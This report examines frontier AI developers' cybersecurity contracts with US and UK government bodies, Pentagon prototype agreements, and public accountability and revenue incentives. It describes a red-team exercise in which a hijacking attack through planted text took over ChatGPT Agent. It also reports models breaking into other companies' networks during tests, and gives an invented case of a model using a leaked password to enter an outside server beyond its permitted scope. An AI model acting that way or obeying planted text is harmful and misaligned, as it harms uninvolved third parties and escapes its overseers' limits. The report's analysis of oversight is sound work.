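# AI developers' cybersecurity work for governments: contracts, incentives and public accountability

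## What AI developers do for government in cybersecurity, and who holds them to account

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several of them, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, now work with governments on cybersecurity. They supply models that search software for weaknesses, send engineers to help officials use those models, and let public institutes test their products by attacking them. Governments have few alternatives because, according to the Lieber Institute's *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict*, states generally do not develop AI technology on their own.

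Cybersecurity work for governments includes attack as well as protection. A model that finds a flaw in a program is useful both to the program's owner, who can repair it, and to an intruder, who can get in through it. Agencies therefore keep flaws secret until they have repaired them, and are even more secretive about flaws in foreign systems that they hope to use. As a result, outsiders see little of the work. This became a practical problem in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' networks during testing. The Intercept recalls these events in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

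### The public bodies

Most of the evidence comes from the United States. Six bodies recur, five American and one British:

- CDAO, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, promotes the use of AI across the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also styled the Department of War since September 2025).
- The National Security Agency (NSA), which belongs to the Pentagon, mainly gathers intelligence and hacks foreign adversaries, in CPO Magazine's summary.
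- Cyber Command runs the military's cyber operations, and 2026 is the first year in which it has had money set aside for AI, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026).
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the main civilian cyber defence agency and helps to protect everything from banks to power plants.
- CAISI, a centre within the standards institute NIST, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities and signs voluntary agreements with their developers.
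- UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also tests frontier models and publishes some of its findings.

CAISI has changed its name twice. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, according to NIST. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The newest name follows a September 2026 executive order that told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order defines the new term the way US law already defined the old one, as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. A federal document about "SI agents" is therefore about ordinary AI agents, which are models connected to tools so that they can take actions as well as produce text.

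### Selling, building and being tested

A developer can deal with a public body in three ways, and they differ in what each side learns about the other.

The simplest arrangement is for a developer to sell an agency access to an existing model or tool. In September 2026, for example, Microsoft offered selected agencies and partners a preview of MDASH on its government cloud. MDASH uses teams of AI agents to find software flaws and check whether an attacker could exploit them, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Microsoft brings AI vulnerability-hunting tool to government cloud*. Sometimes officials get access to a developer's model through another company. The Pentagon gives many of its staff general-purpose models through an Army platform that runs on software from Ask Sage. The developer may then know very little about how officials use its model.

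Building a prototype under contract brings a developer and an agency much closer. The agency pays for something that does not exist yet, and the developer's staff work out with officials what it should do. The best-known examples are the agreements that the CDAO announced in July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each has a ceiling of $200 million, which is the most the government may spend and can be well above what it does spend. The Intercept, which sued to get the paperwork, found that the deals involved "far more than a simple sale of software". A developer doing this work learns about the agency's missions and plans, and some of its secrets.

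A public body can also test a developer's model without being a customer. The developer usually gives it access under a voluntary agreement, often without payment. Tests can measure how good a model is at attacking or how well a product withstands attack. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a test of the second kind. In July 2025, CAISI ran a red-team exercise, an authorised attack meant to expose weaknesses, against ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf.

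CAISI's team found two flaws and at first judged them useless to an attacker because other protections prevented their use. The team then combined them with a hijacking attack, in which text planted in the material an agent reads diverts it from its user's instructions. The combination worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI reported the problem immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

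UK AISI got even deeper access when it tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in the same year. OpenAI supplied unreleased prototypes and versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The institute sent back more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. The testing was efficient because the institute had help that no real attacker would have had. But OpenAI decided how much access to give, and under a voluntary agreement a developer can presumably give less next time.

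In practice the three relationships overlap. A company that sells a model may also send engineers to adapt it, which makes the sale resemble a prototype project. Testing can also inform purchasing. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole federal government, to support the evaluation of models during procurement. A developer that hopes to sell to agencies therefore has a commercial reason to cooperate with a tester, even if the testing is formally voluntary.

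A government cyber contract is a paid agreement under which a developer supplies models, staff or research for a public body's cyber work. It can cover a product or a prototype. The term excludes unpaid tests, and this distinction matters because some duties apply only to contractors.

### One model, defence and attack

Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos model publicly because it could find and exploit security flaws. The company instead gave it to more than 40 companies and organisations. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, was not among them in April 2026, as Axios reported in *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

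By July, CISA was using Mythos to scan the repositories where government agencies keep their software's source code, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic's Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026). The agency's Attack Surface Evaluation team, which assesses security and stages hacking exercises across government, ran the scans to find bugs before foreign spies or criminals did. According to two of the sources, the scans had by then turned up many flaws, though neither gave details. Anthropic did not respond to questions about the scanning, and a CISA representative who had offered to check whether there was anything to share stopped answering emails. The public therefore has a rough description and no figures, even for purely defensive work that most people would probably welcome.

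The same skill can help an operator break into an adversary's network, by finding a flaw in software the adversary runs and a way to exploit it before anyone repairs it. The Financial Times reported that the NSA is using Mythos for offensive operations, according to Tom's Hardware in *NSA using Claude Mythos for offensive cyber operations, report claims*. "Half a dozen" Anthropic staff inside the agency reportedly show officials how to use the model and build custom applications for them. *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (Curry, 2026) cautions that it is unclear whether the NSA has used Mythos in a live operation. The reports are reasonable evidence that the NSA and Anthropic are working together on offence, but not that the model has broken into any particular network.

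In early 2026 the Pentagon was in talks with leading AI companies about automated reconnaissance of China's power grids, utilities and sensitive networks, according to OODA Loop's *Pentagon moves to build AI tools for China cyber operations*. Reconnaissance is the stage before a break-in, and involves mapping a network and looking for ways in.

### What counts as public accountability

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a parliament, a court, an audit office or a single journalist. This definition is narrower than the common use of the word, which is often loose praise for open or well-run institutions.

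For a developer's work with government, the definition reduces to three steps:

1. Someone outside the developer and the agency learns what happened.
2. The responsible party must explain it.
3. A consequence can follow.

The first step is looser than in Bovens's version, where the actor has a duty to inform the forum. Here the forum can also learn the facts from a leak or a lawsuit, since people learn much of what they know about secret work that way. Bovens argues that transparency is necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because information can be public without any particular forum examining it.

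Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the last step, the possibility of a sanction. Some think that reporting, justification and debate are enough. Bovens holds that without a possible sanction, the actor is merely providing information. He defines sanctions broadly, to include fines, resignations and damaging publicity. Different bodies can carry out different steps. An audit office, for example, can expose waste that only parliament can punish. Similarly, a reporter might uncover a failed cyber test, a congressional committee might demand an explanation, and a regulator might impose a fine.

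The ChatGPT Agent case shows that a developer can be open without being publicly accountable. OpenAI published its account in September 2025, about two months after the test, and wrote that outside analysis of this kind "builds accountability and trust". The account is informative, but OpenAI chose what went into it, and members of the public who read it had no right to ask for more. Under Bovens's definition, that is transparency rather than accountability. The flaws were still fixed, so a test can improve security without making anyone publicly accountable.

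### The customer and the public

A government customer is also an accountability forum, and often a strong one. A contract can require the developer to deliver reports and answer questions, and can let the agency withhold payment or end the deal if the answers are poor. All three steps of accountability are then in place, but nobody outside the deal takes part.

A contract that requires a developer to report to the government can also reduce what the public learns. If the work is classified or covered by a confidentiality clause, the developer may not be free to publish an account of a failure that it might otherwise have released. Under the 2025 Pentagon agreements, developers must brief the department on how their models perform, but the public got the documents only through The Intercept's lawsuit, and much of the material was heavily redacted.

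A developer that answers to a government agency also answers indirectly to voters, because the agency works for the public and Congress oversees it. Bovens describes chains of this kind, in which an auditor informs parliament, parliament presses a minister and the minister presses the officials below. The chain works only if each body in it passes on what it knows, and an agency may withhold information to protect an operation or because it shares the blame. If its own staff set up a test that went wrong, for instance, the agency is judging an event it helped to cause. This indirect accountability has some value, but it is weakest in secret work and after joint mistakes, where the public would most need it.

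### Findings and test incidents

What the public can reasonably expect to hear depends on what sort of event took place. An invented case makes the difference clear.

A tax agency wants to know whether an AI model could break into its payroll system. It builds a practice copy, hides a line of text inside, and asks a developer to test whether a model can retrieve it. Security professionals call this a capture-the-flag test. The model finds that the password-reset page accepts any staff number without a further check, so it resets an administrator's password, gets in and retrieves the text. The faulty page is a finding, meaning a weakness that the test revealed. The developer reports it and the agency repairs the real page, which is a good outcome for both.

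Suppose whoever built the copy left in it a working password for an outside payroll company's server. The model, still looking for the text, tries the password, enters the server and opens the salary files of other employers. Its use of the password is a test incident because the model has acted outside the permitted scope. The forgotten password is also a finding, since the agency would want to know about it.

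Findings and incidents call for different treatment. It makes sense to keep a finding secret until someone has fixed the weakness, because publishing it would help attackers. Agencies guard such results closely, especially when a test exposes flaws in secret systems. *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a test with Mythos did this. An incident, however, has a victim who never agreed to take part. The payroll company has no contract with the developer and no right to see the test report. If the developer and the agency treat the whole episode as a confidential finding, the company may never learn that anyone opened its files.

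In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA jointly issued voluntary guidance, NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits its operator set. It also draws a related distinction: the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. In the invented case, the developer has had a control incident and the payroll company has had a cybersecurity incident. If a firewall had blocked the login, the guidance would probably class the episode as a near-miss, meaning an occurrence that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one.

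The official category is broader than the ordinary idea of a test incident because it also covers events in a model's training and everyday use. It is narrower in one respect, because it treats actions that result from an adversary's planted text as instructed. Suppose a hostile message hidden in the practice system had led the model to the outside server. The model would still have left the permitted scope, and the salary files would be just as exposed, but a developer following the guidance could conclude that no control incident had taken place.

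## The kinds of agreement and what the released Pentagon contracts say

US agencies usually get access to a frontier developer's models in one of four ways. An agency can sign an ordinary procurement contract, order through a government-wide purchasing deal, pay for a prototype under an other transaction agreement (OTA), or use another company's product that has the model built in. The choice affects who can bid for the work, which rules bind the two sides, and how much an outsider can read without requesting documents.

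| Route | Competition | Main rules | Published by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary procurement contract | Open to all qualified bidders unless an exception applies | Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) | Usually a notice inviting bids and a record of the award |
| Government-wide deal | Each supplier negotiates with the General Services Administration (GSA); agencies then place orders | FAR, plus the terms the GSA has negotiated | The offer and its main prices |
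| OTA for a prototype | Competitive "to the maximum extent practicable" | A short statute and whatever terms the two sides agree | A record of the award |
| Supply through an intermediary | Among intermediaries, if at all | The intermediary's government contract, plus a private contract with the developer | The intermediary's award, but rarely its terms with the developer |

On all four routes, the text of the agreement normally stays unpublished unless somebody decides, or a court forces somebody, to release it.

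### Ordinary contracts and government-wide deals

Most federal buying follows the FAR, a rulebook with standard clauses on matters such as costs and disputes. An agency normally advertises a large purchase, lets any qualified company bid, and enters the winner and the price in a public database. Pentagon officials told Congress's auditors that ordinary contracts let them see more of a supplier's costs and reduce the risk of overpaying (GAO, *Other Transaction Agreements*, 2025).

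National security exceptions can override the default of public disclosure, even after records have been published. Poulson's *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* describes the unannounced deletion of public records of roughly $200 million in AI surveillance contracts, including a $142 million contract with the staffing company ECS Federal for drone and satellite surveillance. Ten days after Poulson asked about the deletions, a defence official cited national security exceptions in the FAR to justify them. Someone who first searched the database after the deletions would presumably have had no reason to suspect that records were missing.

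Government-wide deals spare each agency the work of negotiating. The GSA keeps a schedule, effectively a catalogue, that any federal agency can order from. xAI announced in July 2025 that its products would be on it, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools*. The GSA also negotiates for the whole government under an initiative called OneGov. Google joined early, offering a temporary 71% discount on its office software in April 2025, and other companies followed.

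OpenAI's September 2026 agreement is the OneGov deal that matters most for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), the deal waives the licence fee, normally $15 per user per month, and halves the price of usage, with no minimum commitment, from October 2026 to the end of 2028. State, local and tribal governments get the same offer, which makes a workforce of about 23 million people eligible.

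Every verified government body also qualifies for Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's advanced access for cyber defenders, at half price. Defenders can request Daybreak Red, at the standard price, for vulnerability research, red-team exercises and "exploit validation" (confirming that an attacker could use a flaw). A county government can therefore obtain tools that could clearly be used for attacks without negotiating its own contract.

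Deals of this kind are easy to find because the supplier wants customers to hear about them. OpenAI's announcement details prices, dates and eligibility but does not mention what the company must tell an agency if a model behaves badly. A buyer would have to look for that in the underlying terms of service.

### Supply through another company

Anthropic's models reached the Pentagon's classified work through Palantir, a data analytics company that already had approval for classified operations. According to *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), that partnership put Anthropic ahead of Google, OpenAI and xAI, whose models were not yet in use on classified systems in early March 2026. The Pentagon separately used Anthropic's technology to analyse imagery and other intelligence under the company's $200 million agreement. A developer can therefore supply the same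 department both directly and through another company, under different terms.

Governments often get AI models through intermediaries. When the CDAO announced the July 2025 agreements, it said staff across the department could also use models embedded in its existing data platforms, including the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for intelligence and battlefield command.

A developer's usage rules may not apply when an intermediary supplies its model. In 2023 OpenAI's policy prohibited military use, yet the Pentagon had access to OpenAI models through Microsoft's Azure cloud. Several OpenAI employees said in TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people* that Microsoft held a licence to the technology and that its service did not fall under the same policies. The developer may also not know how its model is used. The Intercept reports that when Bloomberg asked Anthropic's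 chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. Classification alone might explain his answer, but if a model supplied through an intermediary goes wrong, the agency would naturally contact the intermediary first.

### British contract notices

The United Kingdom has a stronger presumption of publication. Under the Procurement Act 2023, which took effect in February 2025, most public bodies outside Scotland must publish notices at several stages of a purchase, including before they award a contract directly to a chosen supplier. For contracts worth more than £5 million, they must generally also publish a copy of the contract, with redactions where the law allows. Readers can therefore see actual clauses, which US award records do not include. But an authority can exempt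 a contract from the Act on national security grounds, and then it need not publish any of these notices. It can also withhold particular details from a notice on the same grounds. An outsider therefore has no simple way to tell whether a missing notice for cyber work means that no contract exists or that the buyer used the exemption.

### The rules for prototypes

OTAs let the Pentagon and a company negotiate terms from what GAO calls a "blank sheet of paper". Congress first allowed them in 1989, for research projects at one defence agency, and later extended them to prototypes and production across the department. They are meant to attract companies put off by government accounting rules, slow awards and intellectual property demands. Pentagon commitments under OTAs grew from $1.8 billion in the 2016 fiscal year to more than $18 billion in 2024, about $16 billion of it for prototypes. In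 March 2025 the defence secretary made OTAs the default for a large class of software projects. GAO has warned that OTAs risk reducing accountability and transparency because they are exempt from the FAR and its oversight.

Under section 4022 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, which governs prototype other transaction agreements (OTAs), a prototype can be "a pilot or novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes". An existing chatbot adapted for military planners would fit that description. The project must also meet one of four conditions. The easiest for a frontier developer to meet is that a "nontraditional defense contractor" takes part to a significant extent. This category is broad. GAO's figures include Microsoft as a nontraditional contractor, although it received $1.7 billion through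 OTAs between 2021 and 2024.

Approval requirements rise with the expected cost. As the statute stood when the Pentagon made the 2025 awards, they worked as follows:

- For a prototype expected to cost more than $100 million and up to $500 million, a senior contracting official must find in writing that the OTA is essential to the project's success.
- Above $500 million, a more senior official must find that it is essential to national security, and the congressional defence committees must get 30 days' notice.
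- For follow-on production above $100 million, the committees must hear of the decision when the Pentagon makes it.

Each of the four frontier agreements belonged in the lowest of these bands if the Pentagon expected to spend up to the ceiling. Together they could cost $800 million, and a single transaction of that size would have required advance notice to Congress. Four companies were building separate prototypes, which is an ordinary reason for having four agreements, but it also meant that the programme could begin without that notice.

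The follow-on rule gives a prototype agreement much of its commercial value. If the Pentagon used competitive procedures to choose the participants, and they successfully complete the prototype, it can award them a production contract without a new competition, even if the original invitation to bid never mentioned production. A rival that missed the first round may therefore never get to bid on the much larger purchase. The U.S. Code sets no test for success, so the department that commissioned the prototype decides whether it worked.

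The Pentagon tracks production OTAs, which came to $2 billion in 2024, but not ordinary contracts that grew out of prototypes, so it is hard to say how often this happens. GAO recommended that the department track these contracts systematically, and the department agreed. In GAO's sample of 18 weapon systems that began with prototype OTAs, ten planned to move to ordinary contracts for production. The sample is not representative of all OTAs, and software may well move to production differently from missiles and satellites.

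Under section 4021 of the U.S. Code, FOIA cannot compel the Pentagon to release certain company documents for five years after it receives them. The protection covers a company's proposal and supporting documents, as well as business plans and technical information submitted in confidence. It applies whether or not companies competed for the agreement. It should also cover prototype OTAs, because they rest on section 4021. A proposal the Pentagon received in May 2025 would stay protected until May 2030.

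The wording covers material a company submits in a process that could lead to an award. It does not obviously cover the signed agreement or a report the developer delivers while doing the work. An agency could still withhold such a report, but it would have to rely on FOIA's ordinary exemptions for classified information and trade secrets. This matters for test incidents, which a developer would normally report after the award.

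### What the award record shows

OpenAI's agreement shows how little the default record contains. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, an entry in a commercial database of federal awards, lists a prototype OTA with OpenAI's public-sector company that began on June 16, 2025. The entry describes the award as competed but doesn't give the number of bidders. It lists a total potential value of $1,999,999, although the Pentagon's announcement, reproduced on the same page, puts the agreement's value at $200 million, with $1,999,998 committed at the start. By the end of March 2026, the end date had moved from June 2026 to June 2027 and the total potential value had risen by one dollar.

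Published accounts of OpenAI's award differ. Washington Technology describes the June award as similar to, but separate from, the four that the CDAO announced in July, while The Intercept dates all the original deals to July. OpenAI's June and July awards are probably the same agreement, announced twice, but the award entry does not confirm this. Washington Technology also reported that the four companies would compete for task orders, meaning individual jobs under a shared arrangement, whereas HigherGov's entry describes a standalone agreement. Determining whether OpenAI could receive a production contract without further competition would require resolving these differences.

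### What the four companies agreed to do

The Pentagon released more than 400 pages in 2026 after a FOIA lawsuit. They contain far more than the award entry, including the original agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI and some later amendments. According to The Intercept, the companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The applications ranged from logistics to intelligence and warfighting.

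All four agreements provide for sharing information in both directions. The Pentagon may give the companies datasets for testing models on military tasks, briefings on its missions and the threats it faces, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies give feedback on those plans, which determine what the Pentagon will buy next. They also brief officials on how people use frontier models and how they expect the technology to develop. Google's agreement adds classified and unclassified briefings on adversaries' "AI tactics and techniques", and seminars on responsible AI.

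Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher who studies military uses of AI, told The Intercept that this appeared to be the first explicit account of how closely the labs and the Pentagon work together. The account is good evidence of what the two sides planned but weaker evidence of what they did, because an agreement can permit a briefing that never takes place.

The companies also promised "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which they predict dangers that their own future models might create. According to the contracts, frontier labs can see the next wave of technology coming and can help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects that a company forecasting the risks of its own products has a conflict of interest. Khlaaf thinks the forecasts so far have had little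 evidence behind them and have favoured speculative dangers that suit the companies, and would rather the government relied on independent assessments.

Developers have a conflict of interest, but the Pentagon has a reason to ask them for forecasts anyway, because they know things about their unreleased models that no outsider can learn without their help. It would be better to also have an independent team check the developer's forecast against the model itself. A forecast cannot replace an incident report, because it covers what a future model might do. A company could deliver an excellent forecast without disclosing that a current model had left its test environment the week before.

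Engineers and policy experts from all four companies were also to join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through their decisions in an invented crisis. Such an exercise could be a good way to rehearse who notices a test incident, who can stop the model and who phones the owner of the affected system. The published descriptions do not include the scenarios.

Cybersecurity appears in the language common to all four agreements, but only as an example. The Pentagon hoped that exchanges with the companies would allow "iterative refinement" of models for areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. This shows that cyber work was within the agreements' scope, but not whether a company was to search military software for flaws, help defend networks or prepare attacks on foreign ones.

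The list of deliverables, the things a company must hand over, might have answered that question. It grew during the project, but the government redacted the descriptions of the new items, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. Outsiders can see that the Pentagon was buying more than it had first ordered, but not what it added. The government decides whether to claim military secrecy, but corporate confidentiality depends partly on what the developer considers sensitive, so a developer that wanted more openness could presumably give up some of it.

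### OpenAI's amendments

OpenAI's contract documents are the most revealing because they cover a deployment on classified networks. A document that both sides signed on February 6, 2026 indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded version of its agreement, numbered P00003. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), the copy the Pentagon released lists "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" among the deliverables. Mission Models are designed for national security uses, and their definition includes a phrase about refusal rates that OpenAI and the Pentagon say came from a draft.

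On February 27 the two sides signed a further amendment, which opened the military's classified networks to OpenAI's services. It has the same heading on Mission Models, but the government redacted all the text beneath it, along with the whole text of a section called "System Oversight". That title suggests rules about who monitors the system once it is running, which would be among the most useful passages for studying accountability. None of the released xAI or Google documents has such a section, but the Pentagon had not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks, so its absence does not show that they accepted weaker oversight.

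The next day, OpenAI published its own account, *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The company wrote that its models would run only in the cloud, with safety systems that it controls and updates, and that cleared safety researchers would be "in the loop". It also reproduced several clauses, including one that allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes". Others restrict domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes decisions that require human approval.

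The redacted oversight section may contain the arrangements OpenAI described, but the public cannot check whether the contract obliges the Pentagon to accept them. None of the clauses OpenAI published mentions cyber operations. Unless an unpublished clause excludes it, lawful hacking of a foreign network would fall within "all lawful purposes".

One of OpenAI's assurances also goes further than the contract wording it published. The company wrote that its contract holds the Pentagon to today's surveillance and weapons rules, even if the government later changes them. The weapons clause cites a Pentagon directive by its date, January 25, 2023, but the surveillance clause refers to "applicable" directives, which would ordinarily include later versions. OpenAI may be relying on another part of the agreement, but readers cannot confirm that from the published extracts.

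After a public backlash, OpenAI announced on March 2 that it and the Pentagon had added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans to their signed agreement, including surveillance using personal data bought from companies. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. A day later, Axios reported, citing people familiar with the pact, that nobody had formally signed the new language. The February 27 document cannot be the complete deal because it omits a significant restriction.

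Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, argues that contracts between the Pentagon and technology companies increasingly set the rules for military AI, in place of laws and regulations. In the university's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), she doubts that this "regulation by contract" is well suited to surveillance, autonomous weapons or intelligence. The OpenAI amendments support her on at least one point, because the two parties wrote the rule and then decided how much of it to publish, whereas citizens can read a statute.

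### Engineers inside the agencies

The February 27 amendment also provides for OpenAI engineers to work within the military, helping government staff set up and use the system. They can go to "combatant commands, service components, and theatre components", among other places. A combatant command is a headquarters that runs military operations in one region or of one type, and Cyber Command is one of them. The clause would therefore let OpenAI place engineers with the military's hackers, but it does not show that the company has done so.

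In early June 2026, Tom's Hardware relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk only a few months earlier. The engineers might be working under Anthropic's 2025 agreement, a separate contract with the NSA or an arrangement through another company. Each would have its own rules about what Anthropic's staff may report to their employer.

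Engineers inside an agency give the developer a direct view of how officials use its model, which it lacks when it supplies the model through an intermediary. They are also likely to be among the first to notice if the model does something it should not. But an engineer with a security clearance may discuss classified work only with people who have both clearance and a need to know, so a safety team at headquarters might never hear about a failure that an engineer saw. OpenAI's plan to involve cleared safety researchers would help, provided they can see the same work as the engineers.

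### Classified networks

On May 1, 2026, after OpenAI's February deal, the Pentagon signed agreements with a group of AI companies covering its classified systems. IR-IA's *Pentagon signs deals with seven AI companies for classified military systems* (2026) lists seven companies, but the Pentagon's own list has eight: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The Pentagon's list includes frontier developers as well as cloud and chip companies, so a model could reach a classified network directly from its developer or through a listed cloud company.

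Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon's terms, is missing. By September the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Anthropic's competitors were reaching more of the department's ordinary users through GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI portal, where ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini at the end of August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

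The CDAO, which signed the 2025 agreements, is now the Super Intelligence Office. Its head, Cameron Stanley, promised that existing programmes and partnerships would continue "uninterrupted". But the office's redesigned website names only Stanley and the principal deputy, whereas earlier versions listed other officials. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in late November Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who runs the Maven Smart System or describe the office's other senior posts. Members of Congress and reporters may now struggle to find out which official should answer questions about the agreements.

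## How government work changes a developer's incentives

The Pentagon agreements give a developer several reasons to keep the Pentagon happy, and the direct payment is probably the weakest. A developer might also want a larger contract later, access to problems that no private customer has, a say in government strategy, or a better reputation with other buyers. The released contracts show what the Pentagon offered and asked for, but very little about why a company made any particular decision, so most claims about motive are inferences from timing or from what the company stood to gain.

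### Revenue

A developer that depended on the Pentagon's money would find it hard to refuse the department's terms, and might play down failures that put payment at risk. The 2025 agreements are unlikely to create such dependence, because a ceiling of $200 million over two years allows an average of at most $100 million a year.

AI companies usually report a run rate, which is recent revenue projected over a full year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's run rate at $13 billion in August 2025, soon after the awards, and Anthropic's at $9 billion by the end of that year. Anthropic's run rate had reached about $81 billion by October 31, 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier (EconoTimes, *OpenAI's Annualized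 Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026).

| Developer | Date | Run rate | $100 million as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2025 | $13 billion | 0.8% |
| Anthropic | End of 2025 | $9 billion | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | End of November 2026 | $50 billion | 0.2% |
| Anthropic | End of October 2026 | $81 billion | 0.1% |

The two companies count revenue differently. When a customer buys through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the whole payment and treats the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that the widely reported figure of $70 billion for OpenAI was an attempt to apply Anthropic's method. Using that figure would reduce the Pentagon's maximum share to 0.14%. A run rate can also mislead because it projects recent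 sales forward. Anthropic's recorded revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, and $25 million, a quarter of $100 million, is about 0.15% of that. On any of these measures, the agreement is worth a small fraction of 1% of either company's current revenue.

Actual payments may be far lower than the maximum, since the Pentagon initially committed only about $2 million to OpenAI. Anthropic has about $70.7 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, due in the year after September 2026. A full year of the Pentagon's maximum payments would cover about half a day of those obligations.

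The agreement mattered more to Anthropic's revenue when the company signed it in July 2025 than it did later. Annualized revenue rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, so the possible $100 million a year was worth between 1% and 10% of revenue in July. By the end of the year it was worth about 1%, so any financial dependence on the agreement lasted only months.

A developer can have government income beyond the 2025 agreement. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing puts all its government agency contracts at less than 1% of annual revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). In March, however, its finance chief, Krishna Rao, told a court that hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 revenue from Pentagon work alone might be at risk, as The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon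 blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* reports. That is more than the 2025 agreement could pay in an average year. Rao may have included sales through intermediaries such as Palantir, or growth that Anthropic expected. The company was also asking the court for protection, so it had a reason to give a high estimate. Even $500 million would be only 1.5% of the $33.2 billion Anthropic took in during the first nine months of 2026.

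In Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik's resource dependence theory, a standard account in organisational research, a supplier's power over another organisation depends on how much that organisation needs what it supplies and whether it could get it elsewhere. By that test, the Pentagon's payments give it little power over Anthropic or OpenAI. It has more over SpaceX, xAI's owner, which told investors that strong relationships with US agencies are critical to its business. But dependence does not predict which companies accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work. SpaceX accepted them, and so did Google, whose parent company takes in hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

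### Larger deals later

A company hoping for a bigger contract would probably set a low price for its early work, put good staff on a small project, and avoid embarrassing the officials who will judge it. An incident during testing would be especially awkward at the prototype stage, because the company can get follow-on work without a new competition only if the prototype succeeds.

The 2025 prototypes gave developers a real opportunity for further government work. OpenAI, Google and xAI all started with them. The May 2026 agreements for classified systems then took the companies that signed "beyond pilot deals and into day-to-day deployment", according to Financial Radars' *After Rift With Anthropic, DOD Signs With 7 New AI Firms* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report.

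Follow-on work would have to bring in $2.5 billion a year to reach 5% of OpenAI's current revenue. That is 25 times the average annual maximum under the prototype agreement, and about a seventh of everything the Pentagon committed through OTAs in 2024. It would be a lot of money for one AI supplier, but a department with a budget of nearly $1 trillion could conceivably spend it. The hope of such a contract could therefore influence OpenAI, even though losing the present one would barely affect its revenue.

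Anthropic's behaviour is the best evidence against a strong version of this argument. According to Anthropic's *Complaint* (2026), filed in March, Claude was reportedly the Pentagon's most widely used frontier model and the only one on its classified systems. No competitor was better placed for follow-on work, yet Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI reached its own classified deal within hours of the Pentagon declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the deal "definitely rushed". A developer that holds out may therefore expect to lose the work to a rival, which weakens its bargaining position even if it does not need the money.

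Nothing in the released documents shows a developer hiding a failure to protect a future contract. That part of the argument is inference.

### Classified problems and feedback

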